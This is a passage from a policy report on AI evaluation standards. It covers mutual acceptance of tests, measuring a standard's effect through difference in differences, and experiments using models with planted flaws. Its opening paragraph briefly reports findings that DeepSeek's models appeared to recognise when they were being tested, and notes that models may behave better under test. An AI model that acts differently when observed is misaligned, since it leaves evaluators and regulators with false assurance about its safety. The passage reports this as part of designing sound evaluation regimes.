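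The first condition is harder to transfer to AI, because chemists have a collection of agreed test methods and AI evaluators have few that everyone accepts. An AI model, unlike a chemical, may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Concordia and Fangcun both found signs that DeepSeek's models recognised tests. For now, a regime could require mutual acceptance for simple automated tests and let each member decide whether to accept the rest.

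### What data would settle the matter

Nobody has measured how many developers looser criteria attract, or how many careful developers they make less careful. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a contractor's report for the American standards institute NIST, finds very little work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. One reason is that people often count publishing a standard as success. Lane outlines a method for finding out what a standard changes, borrowed from evaluations of social and medical programmes.

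The central idea is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the standard or with a different one. Suppose a regime loosens its criteria for cyber tests but not for biological ones. Over the next year, the number of developers submitting cyber tests rises from four to nine, and the number submitting biological tests rises from four to seven. The biological increase suggests that about three of the new cyber developers would have joined anyway, so a reasonable estimate is that loosening brought in two rather than all five. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that both numbers would have risen equally without the change, which the regime could check by looking at earlier years.

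Comparing developers that adopt a standard with those that don't would be misleading, because developers decide for themselves whether to adopt it. Lane warns that firms that join a voluntary standard may differ systematically from those that don't. A developer that already tests carefully is more likely to sign up, and its careful testing would then look like an effect of the standard.

The regime also has to follow individual developers, to tell whether existing members are lowering their standards or developers with weaker evaluations are joining. In the two-tier example, the average detection rate falls from 80% to about 58% when the five newcomers join, although none of the original four has changed anything. An opponent of loosening could cite that drop as proof of decline, so the regime needs to check how many days of access the original four give afterwards, which versions of the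 model they provide, and how many of the STREAM criteria their reports meet.

Lane recommends collecting such data before the change, since nobody can reliably reconstruct the baseline later. She also suggests several ways to measure adoption, including surveys, citations, and checks of whether published documents follow the standard. The checks are the most useful here, because a developer can cite a standard without following it. Ideally an independent body would do the measuring, because the regime's own staff want it to succeed.

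Two quantities in the calculation, detection rates and the harm of false assurance, need their own experiments. A regime could estimate detection rates by giving evaluators in each tier a model with a planted flaw and counting how many find it. It could estimate the harm of false assurance by showing buyers the same result with different labels and asking what they would use the model for. Neither experiment requires a developer to submit anything, and the second would cost no more than an ordinary survey.

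The small number of leading developers will limit any such study. With ten companies, one merger or scandal could hide the effect of a rule, so it would be better to compare individual model releases, which are more numerous. Illinois's audit duty will apply only to developers above a revenue threshold, so researchers could compare what companies above and below it disclose. If they start recording those disclosures now, they would have at least a year of baseline data before the duty takes effect in 2028.
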